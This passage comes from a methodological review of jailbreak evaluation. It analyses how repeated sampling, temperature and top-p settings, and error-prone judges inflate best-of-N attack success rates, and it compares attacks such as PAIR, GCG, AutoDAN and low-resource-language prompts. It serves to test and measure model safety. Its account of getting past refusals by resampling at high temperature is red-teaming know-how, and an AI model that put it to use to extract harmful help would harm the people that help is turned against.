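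Biroli suggests that the crossover comes from the length of the list, since the hardest request on any finite list eventually dominates the average. In random subsets of the 400 requests, Biroli found that the crossover moved to larger N as the subsets grew. If the model's behavior gave every request a minimum chance of success, the crossover would have settled at a fixed N.

The judge can produce the same pattern. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless completions, a request that can never succeed will still appear to succeed in 1% of attempts. When Biroli checked the 20 hardest requests for Qwen2.5 3B by hand, almost all the successes that only the lenient judge had flagged were false.

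These results explain the crossover in Biroli's data, but they don't rule out a real crossover under the stronger attacks that Halder and colleagues used. Repeating the subset test with those attacks, a longer list and a more accurate judge would test this directly.

### The same divide in learning theory

Researchers in multiple instance learning faced the question of independence in the 1990s. They wanted to know under what conditions a program can use labelled bags to learn a rule for labelling new ones. In the standard theory, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a learning method must have a high probability of finding a rule with a small error, using a reasonable number of examples and a reasonable amount of time.

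Blum and Kalai (1998), in *A Note on Learning from Multiple-Instance Examples*, solved the problem for bags of independent instances by turning it into ordinary learning with some wrong labels. They take one instance from each bag and give it the bag's label. This label is wrong only when a negative instance comes from a positive bag. Because the errors go in only one direction, they are called one-sided noise.

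Independence makes this noise easy to handle. If a share q of all instances is positive and each bag holds r instances, a negative instance gets the wrong label whenever at least one of the other r − 1 is positive. The chance of that is

1 − (1 − q)^(r − 1)

which is the familiar jailbreak formula with one attempt fewer. It is the same for every negative instance. With q = 1% and r = 100, it is 63%. Any method that can learn in spite of such noise can therefore learn from bags.

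Without independence, the chance of a wrong label can depend on the instance. Every keychain from the office that has the key to the building's front door may also have the key to the supply room. The front door key doesn't open the supply room, but it would always get a positive label, and more keychains from the same office would not correct the mistake.

Sabato and Tishby consider independence implausible for most applications, because a bag usually describes one object whose parts are related. They also report a 1998 result by Auer and colleagues about bags with arbitrary dependence, for rules that take the form of a box of permitted ranges, like the one Dietterich and colleagues used for musk. If a method could always find such a box in time polynomial in the bag size and the number of measurements, it could also efficiently learn a broad class of logical formulas. That is possible only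 if RP = NP, which would mean that fast randomised algorithms exist for a huge range of problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

Sabato and Tishby also drop independence, but they study how many bags a learner needs rather than how long the computation takes. They find that this number grows only logarithmically with bag size. They derive this by counting the ways rules can label the data. Given m bags of r instances each, two rules that agree on all mr instances must also agree on all m bags, so the rules can label the bags in at most as many ways as they can label the instances.

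Let d be the VC dimension of the rules for instances, meaning the largest number of instances that these rules can label in every possible way. A standard result called Sauer's lemma then limits the number of ways to label mr instances to (emr/d)^d, where e is about 2.718 and mr is at least d. Labelling m bags in every possible way requires 2^m different labellings, so

2^m ≤ (emr/d)^d

For large r, this limits m to roughly d log r. The VC dimension of the rules for bags therefore grows at most logarithmically with r, and so does the number of bags a learner needs. The argument holds however the instances in a bag are related, provided the bags are drawn independently. The hardness result still stands, because a program with enough examples may still need too long to find a good rule.

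These theorems are about learning a classifier from labelled bags, and they don't justify treating attempts as independent. Sabato and Tishby's bound depends on the size of a bag and holds however the instances in it depend on each other. In the invented example, 100 completions of one wording and single completions of 100 wordings both make a bag of size 100. The bound is therefore the same for both, even though the first bag is positive 10% of the time and the second 99% of the time.

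## Temperature and other sampling settings

Sampling settings affect how much two completions of the same prompt differ. The software divides the model's scores by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and a high one spreads it more evenly. Top-k and top-p sampling drop unlikely tokens, so a small k or p makes completions more alike.

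Suppose, for illustration, that a reply has only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a helpful answer, and that this choice settles the outcome. At the standard temperature of 1, the helpful token has a probability of 3% on a hard request and 97% on an easy one. The formula for token probabilities then gives these chances of success:

| Temperature | Hard request | Easy request |
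|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 0% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 3% | 97% |
| 2 | 15% | 85% |

A higher temperature pulls both chances towards 50%, so it helps the attacker on the hard request but hurts them on the easy one. A top-p cut-off of 95% can cancel that benefit. At temperature 1, the refusal token on the hard request has more than 95% of the probability, so the software drops the helpful token and every attempt will fail. At temperature 2, the refusal token has only 85%, so the same cut-off keeps both tokens if the software applies the temperature first.

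### A hundred copies of one attempt

One hundred attempts with the same wording, greedy decoding and a fixed seed are effectively one attempt, as the previous section showed. A fixed seed alone has this effect at any temperature, because the software repeats the same draws. The bag then has a size of one, and the tester's reported ASR@100 is actually the one-shot rate.

In practice, the copies may be imperfect. Top-k sampling with k = 1 should be the same as greedy decoding, but Chouldechova and colleagues sometimes got different texts from it, which they attributed to number formats and to splitting the model across several graphics processors. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two of Anthropic's models at temperature 0. Repeated answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A bag of 100 attempts at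 temperature 0 can therefore have an effective size anywhere from one to 100, and the reader can't determine it from the temperature setting alone.

Testers should report the number of distinct responses for each bag, since an average over all the bags can hide a few bags that consist of copies. They should also state what they counted. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, reports exactly 100 unique samples for every combination of prompt and temperature, including temperature 0. If this means 100 different texts, it is surprising, given how often answers at temperature 0 match elsewhere. If it means 100 log entries, some of the responses could still be copies.

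The listed settings can also be misleading. Nguyen and colleagues give a seed of 0 for their main benchmark and write that the experiment with 100 samples per request used the same decoding settings. Using the same seed for every sample would have produced 100 identical responses. But under the same judge, Llama 2's success rate on the unaltered requests rose from zero with one response to 50% with 100, so the responses must have varied. A count of distinct responses would have shown this directly.

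Identical refusals from a filter may count as many attempts or only one, depending on what the filter checks. If it checks the model's output, it may replace 100 different completions with the same stock message, in which case the tester has made 100 genuine attempts. If a deterministic filter checks the prompt, the first refusal is a genuine result, but repeating the same prompt adds no information. Testers who can see which component produced each refusal should record it, because the two cases can't be distinguished from the text alone.

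### Forty-nine settings, 49 samples each

The Generation Exploitation attack changes these settings, and its inventors, Huang and colleagues, concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. But as an earlier section explained, they compared a best-of-392 rate with a one-shot rate, which doesn't show whether the settings themselves had any effect.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. They kept the original 100 requests, 49 settings and judge (a small classifier). But they drew 49 completions for each request under each setting, instead of the eight that Huang and colleagues had drawn, for a total of 240,100 per model. This let them separate the effect of a setting from the effect of more attempts. They also ran temperatures of 1.5 and 2.0, because the original temperatures stopped at 1.0.

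On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 under every setting except the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, with all 49 completions drawn under a single setting, rose with temperature, k and p. On the 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more noticeably with temperature, so part of the increase in its best-of-49 rate may reflect a higher average chance of success.

For the 13B model, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 increased the best-of-49 rate without improving the average attempt. Success became less likely on many requests, but more requests moved from a practically zero chance of success to a small one. These changes roughly cancel in the average, but not in the best-of-49 rate. A request whose chance of success per attempt falls from 90% to 60% will still almost certainly succeed at least once in 49 attempts, while one that rises from zero to 5% goes from never succeeding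 to a 92% chance of at least one success.

The two-token example behaves in much the same way. On a list where one request in five is easy and the others are hard, the rates are:

| Temperature | One-shot rate | Best-of-49 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 24% |
| 1 | 22% | 82% |
| 2 | 29% | almost 100% |

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the settings raise the success rate only when they produce varied completions and the scoring rule counts just the best of many.

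The barrier formula in *Escaping Alignment* also covers other temperatures. At temperature T, the success probability of a wording is

p = e^(−α − η/T)

so the request's part of the barrier, α, stays the same and only the wording's part, η, shrinks as the temperature rises. With α = 2 and η = 3, p is 0.7% at temperature 1 and 3% at temperature 2, and it can never exceed 13.5%. Biroli fitted α on data from temperature 1 and predicted success rates on 100 requests at four other temperatures. The errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than with a formula that divides both parts by T.

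Under this law, a higher temperature never makes a wording less likely to work, which seems to contradict the drops in success rate that Chouldechova and colleagues observed. The likely reason is that Biroli tuned the attack so that attempts typically succeeded only a few per cent of the time. Nearly all the requests were therefore hard ones, for which both accounts predict that success rises with temperature. The formula shouldn't be used for requests that a model usually answers.

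### Plain resampling as a baseline

If varied completions and many attempts are enough to produce a high rate, a sophisticated attack should have to beat plain repetition. Chu and colleagues, in their comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, gave each attack about 50 attempts per request but gave the unaltered request only one. Chouldechova and colleagues took the same 160 requests and drew 50 completions of each from Llama 2 7B Chat at temperature 2.0. At least one completion succeeded on 83% of them. (The paper's main text names the 7B model, but its appendix mentions the 13B model for these requests.)

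The best attack in the original comparison, LAA, had a published rate of 0.88 ± 0.04 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that LAA's 0.88 can't be compared directly with repetition's 0.83 because the judges were different, though they expect the two judges to agree on most responses. The result makes it doubtful how much of LAA's rate comes from its prompts and how much from having 50 chances, but it doesn't show that LAA is no better than repetition.

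The 0.83 is also a poor measure of danger. Many of the 160 requests aren't really harmful, such as one that asks how the subscription model of adult websites works. Chu and colleagues reported that Llama 2 7B already complied with 31% of them on a single attempt. The same weakness affects the attacks' rates, so it matters less for comparing attacks with repetition than for claims about the model's safety.

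Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes an attack and reports its best-of-K rate show that the attack beats K plain repetitions. Nguyen and colleagues add that the baseline should use the same generation settings as the attack. Their own baseline didn't need an extreme temperature. They used 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, with top-k = 40 and top-p = 0.9.

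*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that LAA's success rate under ordinary conditions rose from 2% at temperature 0 to 20% at temperature 1. It also notes that published evaluations used a temperature of 1.0 for LAA, 0.7 for AutoDAN and 0 for PAIR. When the model was given different personas, the differences in success rate between them were largest at temperature 0 for LAA but grew with temperature for AutoDAN. No single correction for temperature would therefore make the published rates comparable.

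### Do newer models behave the same way?

Larsen's 2025 study used somewhat newer models than Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and found a similar pattern. With five seeds at each temperature, the share of prompts that got more than one label rose from 5–12% at temperature 0 to 13–24% at temperature 1.0. But the share of responses that fully complied was lowest at temperature 1.0 (3.0%). Larsen suggests that some of these responses were too incoherent to count as compliance. A single response from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the verdict from many samples 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at 1.0, so testing a request only once becomes less reliable as the temperature rises.

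Broadwater found that temperature had a small effect on single responses from Google's compact model Gemma 3N. The failure rate was 5.5% at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1.0. In a second experiment with four models, including OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o, failures again became more common as the temperature rose. But the number of samples per prompt fell from 100 at temperature 0 to 20 at 0.8. That is acceptable for average failure rates, but any-success rates from the same data would make the higher temperature look safer by comparison, because its bags were smaller.

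Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test, reported in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, on seven open-weight models, including Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and three versions of Gemma 4. They first recorded which of 2,650 prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then drew ten responses to every prompt at temperature 2.0. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts got at least one coherent response that wasn't a refusal.

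Those figures show that refusals are still sensitive to temperature, but they don't measure how often models give harmful help. About half of the 2,650 prompts are ones a model should answer, so some of the refusals were mistakes, and a response can avoid refusing without being useful to an attacker. Newer models are also not clearly steadier. On the largest of the three prompt sets, Qwen3.8 27B kept to the refusal it gave under greedy decoding in 84% of responses, compared with 91% for the older, smaller Qwen2.5 7B.

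Howard and colleagues also propose a defence. The software first generates a greedy answer and returns it if it is a refusal. Otherwise, the software discards it and samples normally. This cut the share of refused prompts that produced at least one coherent non-refusal in ten responses to between 1.5% and 11.9%. In effect, an attacker who repeats a refused prompt gets copies of the same refusal. The defence is less effective against an attacker who changes the wording each time, because each new wording gets its own greedy answer.

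All these models except GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, are small enough to run on a few graphics processors. Outsiders would find it hard to repeat such tests on the newest closed models, because users can't set the temperature on many of them.

### What an outside user can change

Someone who downloads an open-weight model controls every setting and can rewrite the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and leave out any filter. The model's developer should assume that attackers will pick whichever settings suit them best.

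Customers of a hosted model have less control. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave language models an economics exam, reports that OpenAI's API returns an error if a request to a reasoning model sets the temperature. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) counted 33 models that reject or ignore the temperature, and another 25 that don't accept a seed. In an ordinary chat application, users can usually change only the wording of a prompt and how often they send it.

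An attack that searches through 49 settings won't work on a model with a locked temperature, but repetition still will, because the provider's default usually involves random sampling. The lock also prevents testers from running a deterministic control. If the service silently ignores the setting, the log will show "temperature 0" while the responses come from an unknown default. For hosted models, the rate under the default settings matters most. Nguyen and colleagues similarly accept deterministic decoding as a control, but not as the only test when real use involves random sampling.

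### Settings that belong with the label

Monteuuis and colleagues argue that the target model's temperature hardly needs reporting. When they re-ran finished jailbreak prompts at temperatures from 0 to 1.0, success rates changed by at most 18 percentage points, in no consistent direction, and the ranking of the attacks stayed the same. But they measured whether a prompt works on a single run, or on every one of several runs, and not whether it works at least once in ten. Their finding fits the flat one-shot rate that Chouldechova and colleagues measured, but it doesn't apply to the standard assumption, under which temperature can matter a great deal.

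A report of a bag label should include the temperature, top-k and top-p, any penalty for repeated words, the limit on response length, and whether the seed changed between attempts. It should note any of these settings that the provider hides or fixes, and include the number of attempts and the number of distinct responses.

The system prompt can matter as much as any of these. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* cites earlier work in which the system prompt and the chat template (the format that marks who is speaking) substantially changed success rates. For the small Qwen model from the first section, a basic safety prompt cut the any-success rate to about a tenth.

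A label can describe a bare model or a whole product with its filters and fallback models, and the two may behave differently on the same request. Monteuuis and colleagues note that companies rarely disclose how these safeguards work, which makes it hard to trace a refusal to its source. Testers can still state which product they used, how they accessed it and when, since a company can change a filter overnight without renaming the model.

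## Judge errors when only the best attempt counts

A single wrong verdict from the judge can make a bag positive. Suppose a judge mistakes 1% of harmless responses for successful jailbreaks, independently each time. In a bag of 100 harmless responses, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is the same formula as for repeated attempts, with the judge's error rate in place of the attack's chance of success. If the judge's error rate is only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 9.5%, but it rises to about 63% again in a bag of 1,000 responses.

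### From one verdict to N

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the one-shot rate that an imperfect judge will produce on average. Let α be the true share of successful attempts, TPR the judge's true-positive rate (the share of real successes it passes) and FPR its false-positive rate (the share of failures it passes). Then

expected one-shot rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have an α of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These rates would result if the judge passed 76% of successes and 16% of failures from one model, and 90% and 30% from the other. A judge's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a comparison is fair. They also cite a real case in which two different judges often mistook Claude 2.1's safe responses for harmful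 ones but rarely made this mistake with other models.

With N attempts, the calculation has to start from each request. If a request has a per-attempt success probability p, the judge passes any one attempt with probability

q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If the attempts and the judge's errors are independent, the expected ASR@N is the average over requests of

1 − (1 − q)^N

When only the best attempt counts, false passes distort the measured success rate far more than missed successes do. Take a request with p = 0.1%, a judge with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%, and 100 attempts. The true chance of at least one success is 9.5%, but the chance that the judge marks the bag of attempts positive is 66%. Without false passes, it would be 7.7%, close to the true value. On an easier request, with p = 5%, missing a fifth of the successes lowers the figure only from 99.4% to 98.3%, because a success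 missed in one attempt can be followed by one that is detected in another.

Error rates in this range are realistic. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its automated judging with human labels on 600 jailbreak attempts. The automated judging wrongly passed 2.3% of failures and missed 23.6% of successes, even though three separate evaluators had to agree before a response passed. At that false positive rate, a bag of 100 harmless responses would get a false positive label 90% of the time. For two of the four models, the sample held equal numbers of passed and rejected responses, so the false positive rate on an ordinary log may differ. The leaderboard's main measure is much less affected by such errors, because it counts a jailbreak as universal only if it works on more than 75% of the requests in some domain.

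### The highest score is partly luck

A judge's score reflects both the quality of a response and the judge's error. When a tester takes the highest of 100 scores, responses the judge overrates are more likely to be chosen. If all 100 responses are equally useless, error alone decides which one scores highest. The judge that Huang and colleagues used for Generation Exploitation sometimes counted responses as successful jailbreaks when they contained only an end-of-text marker. One such response would be enough to make a bag positive, and the researchers had to filter these responses out.

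The StrongREJECT instructions add to the problem because they require the judge to give the higher score when in doubt. An answer rated 3 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness scores exactly 0.5, which doesn't count as a success, but one more point on either scale would make it count.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested how much judge errors matter, using 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested but the lowest after a correction for false passes. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of passed responses that humans also called harmful. This underestimates success for bags with several passes, because only one pass needs to be real. If 20% of passes are real and a bag has ten, the chance that at least one is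 real is 89%, assuming independence. The study recommends collecting several passes per request for this reason.

The paper found that four other judges agreed with humans only slightly more often than chance. But the human labellers saw only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already rated as successful, so the sample left out the obvious refusals that make up most of a log. The result is therefore weak evidence of a judge's accuracy on a whole log. It is more worrying for the maximum score, which depends on responses like the ones in the sample.

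A pass also deserves less trust the later it comes. By Bayes' rule, the share of passes that are false is

FPR × (1 − p) / q

If a judge catches every success and has a false positive rate of 1%, the chance that a first pass is false is 4% for a request where each attempt has a 20% chance of success, and 91% where that chance is 0.1%. Easy requests usually get their first pass within a few attempts, so a first pass on attempt 80 probably belongs to a hard request, where it is more likely to be false. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern in programming tasks. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found it in mathematics, after humans rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted. Of the accepted answers, 28% were wrong on problems that needed two attempts, 35% on those that needed three or four, and 49% on those that needed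 five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the answers found only a quarter to a half as many errors as the humans did.

### Errors that a whole bag shares

A judge may have trouble with a particular topic or style of answer, so its errors can cluster in certain bags. Suppose the false-positive rate is 10% on one request in ten and zero on the others, for an average of 1%. With 100 harmless responses per request, about 10% of bags will be wrongly positive, compared with 63% if the rate were 1% on every request. Clustering therefore produces fewer wrong bags, but they are harder to spot because each has about ten passes, which looks like strong evidence.

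Biroli found errors of this kind in *Escaping Alignment* by labelling 500 responses by hand without seeing the two judges' verdicts. The responses came from the run with 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests.

| Judge | Requests with no pass in 10,000 attempts | Passed responses that were harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0 | 14% |
| HarmBench classifier | 5 | 79% |
| Both had to agree | 39 | 88% |

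The false passes on the 20 hardest requests were clustered in this way. On these requests, Granite alone passed about 145 responses per request, and only two of the 97 passed responses with a clear human label were harmful. Collecting several passes would not have exposed these mistakes.

Asking the same judge again has a similar weakness. Monteuuis and colleagues propose judging each response several times and counting it only if every verdict is "harmful". This removes errors from the judge's random sampling, but a judge that consistently mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one will still count it. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) accounts for this by including the correlation between repeated checks in its model of how much checking is worthwhile.

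A second judge helps more if its mistakes differ from the first judge's. In an illustration from *Agentic Security* (2026), 5% of attempts succeed and a crude first judge passes 90% of successes and 30% of failures, so only 14% of its passes are real. A second judge then reviews those passes, keeping 85% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. This raises the share of real passes to 57% if the second judge's errors are independent of the first's, but the second review adds nothing if both judges fail on the same responses.

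*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five judges from different companies and required four to agree that an attempt was harmful. Over 6,840 attempts, four of the judges each labeled between 58.3% and 66.5% harmful, while the fifth labeled 20.0% harmful. When the fifth judge did not label an attempt harmful, all four others had to do so for it to count. Even unanimity isn't proof, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges nearly always agreed with one another and were often wrong.

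### Eight attacks under three judges

An October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much the choice of judge can change a published rate. They ran eight attacks on three small open models (Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B), using the same 50 AdvBench requests. The first judge, keyword matching, counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a successful jailbreak. The second was the classifier from Generation Exploitation, and the third was Qwen3 30B with the StrongREJECT instructions. The table combines the three models, so each rate covers 150 cases.

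| Attack | Final responses per request | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource languages | 4 | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 3 | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting | 5 | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 1 | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 1 | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 1 | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 5 | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
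| In-context examples | 1 | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Unaltered request | 1 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The low-resource language attack had the highest success rate under keyword matching and the lowest under the Qwen3 judge. Nguyen and colleagues found that 31 of Vicuna's 50 final responses merely translated the request back into English. Those responses contain no refusal, but they don't help anyone do harm. The three attacks with the highest keyword rates all gave the judge several responses per request, as the formula for N attempts would predict, although the attacks differ in other ways too.

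No judge was always the strictest. The classifier counted no successes for DeepInception, while the Qwen3 judge counted 56 out of 150. Keyword matching can also be too strict. On Vicuna, it counted the persuasion attack as successful on 92% of requests, while the Qwen3 judge counted it as successful on all of them.

In the experiment with 100 samples of each unaltered request, the classifier gave a success rate of 80%, compared with 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the Qwen3 judge. A judge that wrongly counted 0.7% of harmless responses as successes, with independent errors, would produce that 50% even if no attempt had succeeded. The best evidence that most of the successes the Qwen3 judge found are real comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who also inspected the responses by hand and put the rate at about 42%. They call this an informal observation based on subjective judgement.

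Judge errors may also have contributed to the reversal between DeepInception and the rewriting attack on Vicuna, described earlier. Each extra response gave DeepInception another chance to succeed and the Qwen3 judge another chance to err, and the published rates don't separate these two effects.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent reference labels for individual responses, so they can't calculate any judge's error rates or say which judge was wrong when two disagreed. The original validation of StrongREJECT doesn't cover their version, because they replaced the model that applies its instructions. Qwen3 30B helped run two of the attacks it judged, PAIR and persuasion, and it rated persuasion highest. They ran each experiment once, don't claim statistical significance, and acknowledge that some details of which responses each judge saw are missing. The table covers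 only three small models and 50 requests, so it shouldn't be used as a general ranking of attacks, but it is good evidence that such rankings can depend on the judge.

### Reviewing the witness

One witness is enough to make a bag positive, so a reviewer can check a positive label by carefully examining the most promising candidate. If it is a real witness, the label is correct even if the judge made errors elsewhere in the bag. If not, the reviewer moves on to the next candidate. In the 100-sample experiment, a reviewer could confirm all 25 positive requests under the Qwen3 judge by examining as few as 25 of the 5,000 responses.

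The number of reviews a bag needs depends on the judge. At the rates in Biroli's audit, a reviewer would need to read, on average, between one and two responses passed by the HarmBench classifier to find a real success, or about seven passed by Granite. On the 20 hardest requests, the reviewer would need to read nearly 50 of the responses that only Granite had passed.

A tester who stops at the first attempt the judge passes has no other candidate if the review rejects it, and has to resume sampling. It is safer to review each pass before stopping, or to keep sampling until there are several passes.

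Reviewers also make mistakes, and reviewing candidates until one passes has the same problem as taking the maximum score. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 2% of harmless responses, the chance of accepting at least one out of 50 is 64%. A witness accepted after dozens of rejections should therefore get a second, independent review.

### What the reviewer should check

The reviewer should compare the response with the original request, not with the attack's wording. Otherwise, a correct translation or a harmless story could pass as a success. Timm and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it was relevant to the original goal and gave specific, actionable guidance. For technical requests, it also had to be detailed and consistent enough for an expert to assess its accuracy. Their reviewers judged the substance and ignored disclaimers and compliant-sounding openings. Two people independently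 labelled a fifth of the sample and agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

These reviewers weren't subject experts, so they could tell whether an answer was checkable but not always whether it was right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used a looser standard, so a response could be labeled harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. The study also cites earlier work that found invented or useless instructions in many supposed jailbreaks. The looser standard is enough for testing whether a model refuses, but a claim that the model gives dangerous help requires someone to check that the help is correct.

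Nguyen and colleagues point out that this depends on the type of harm. Instructions for a dangerous activity may have to be accurate to be useful, while a harassing message does harm as it stands. The tester should therefore write down a standard for each type of request before the review begins.

One way to measure a response's usefulness is to compare it with what an unprotected model would provide. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counted a response as a success if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score under a marking scheme for that request. This helps to exclude vague answers, but if the unprotected model is weak, a poor answer can still count as a success.

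### No shortcut for a negative bag

Confirming a negative label would mean reviewing all N attempts. Testers can review a sample of the rejected responses instead, but finding no missed successes in the sample doesn't prove that there are none in the rest. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, audited equal numbers of judged successes and failures. All the errors it found were false successes, but it warns that the judge may still have missed some real successes. Timm and colleagues' evaluators mostly made the opposite error and missed a third of the successful attempts in biology.

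Biroli found three harmful responses among 96 that both judges had rejected. The judges rejected about 3.8 million responses in all, so at that rate they missed roughly 120,000 harmful ones, about four times as many as they caught between them. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the audit counted even partial or degraded help as harmful. But even at a rate of about 1%, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, the judges would have missed more harmful responses than they caught.

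Some attempts never get a proper verdict, for example because the call failed or the provider blocked the response. According to *Agentic Security*, testing software often records these as failed attacks. A bag with a confirmed witness is positive whatever its unscored attempts contain, but a bag with unscored attempts and no witness should count as undetermined.

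## What a bag of failures shows

A bag is labeled positive if at least one attempt succeeds, so a negative label means only that every attempt the tester made failed. The tester can use those failures to put an upper limit on how likely the next attempt is to succeed, but the limit holds only for attempts of the same kind.

### The bound after N failures

Suppose N independent attempts on a request all fail. If the per-attempt success probability is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^N, so a large p would make the result very surprising. By convention, statisticians rule out every p that would give N failures less than 5% of the time. The largest remaining p satisfies

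(1 − p)^N = 0.05

and therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

After 100 failed attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attempt is 2.95%. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small medical trials in which no patient has a side effect.

Taking logarithms simplifies the bound to about 3/N, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never had a particular complication, provided they have done more than 30 operations.

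| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on p | Chance of this result if p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 90% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 59% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 37% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.005% |

If p is 0.1%, a test with 100 attempts finds no successful jailbreak about nine times in ten, while a test with 10,000 almost always finds one.

Even if p is below a bound of 3%, an attacker who can also make 100 attempts may still be likely to succeed. At p = 2.95%, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Pooling requests tightens the bound only on the average p. If 100 attempts on each of 200 requests all fail, that bound is 0.015%, but p could still be almost 3% on one request if it is zero on the others.

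The 95% means that if p were above the bound, the test would have had more than a 95% chance of finding a success. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that p is below the bound, but that chance depends on what the tester believed beforehand. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much this matters with a medical example. A contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives a bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Someone who expected the new agent to resemble the old one could be 95% sure that its risk is below 0.11%. Even the standard ways of expressing no prior opinion give bounds ranging from almost zero to 1.8%.

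They also warn that a cautious bound can make a later calculation misleading. The newborn daughter of one of them got the first positive result from a screening test that had already given about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder was 1.8% if they used the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate, and 5.3% if they used their best estimate of that rate. A tester who uses the cautious bound for a jailbreak judge that made no mistakes in an audit will likewise be too quick to dismiss a real success as an error.

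### When failures are strong evidence

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that failed jailbreak attempts can be good evidence about how often a model gives harmful answers. Kaur compares two hypotheses about this rate, one half the other. With 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and rates of 1% and 0.5%, a test with no harmful answers is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely, so the same result is almost no evidence for the lower rate.

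Kaur calculates that, with 520 prompts, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the higher rate is above about 0.13%. Once the higher rate is above about 0.27%, one harmful answer in 520 also favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would produce more on average. A rate of 1%, for example, would produce about five.

None of this changes the asymmetry in the standard assumption, which concerns whether the model can fail at all. Kaur agrees that a reproduced harmful answer proves that it can, whereas no number of failed jailbreak attempts can rule this out.

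### Ten wordings with ten completions each

The derivation assumed independent attempts. Suppose instead that a tester draws ten wordings at random from some source and collects ten completions of each, and all 100 attempts fail. Even if ten completions were enough to classify each wording perfectly as vulnerable or safe, the tester would have examined only ten wordings. The bound on the share of vulnerable wordings is then

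1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

instead of 3%.

Ten completions can also miss a vulnerable wording. A wording that works 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, and if all vulnerable wordings were like that, the bound on their share would rise to about 65%. The 26% is still a valid bound on the average success rate of an attempt with a new wording, since no wording is more likely to fail ten times than to fail once. More completions of the same ten wordings can't guarantee a lower bound. If all 100 attempts are copies, the effective number of attempts is one and the bound is 95%.

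If an expert runs an adaptive attack of 100 prompts, basing each on the reply to the last, Kaur counts one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different person or a fresh seed. Trajectory Labs' testers sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Dividing three by 6,500 gives an upper bound of about 0.05% per request, but if their work was a single campaign, the upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds is 95%.

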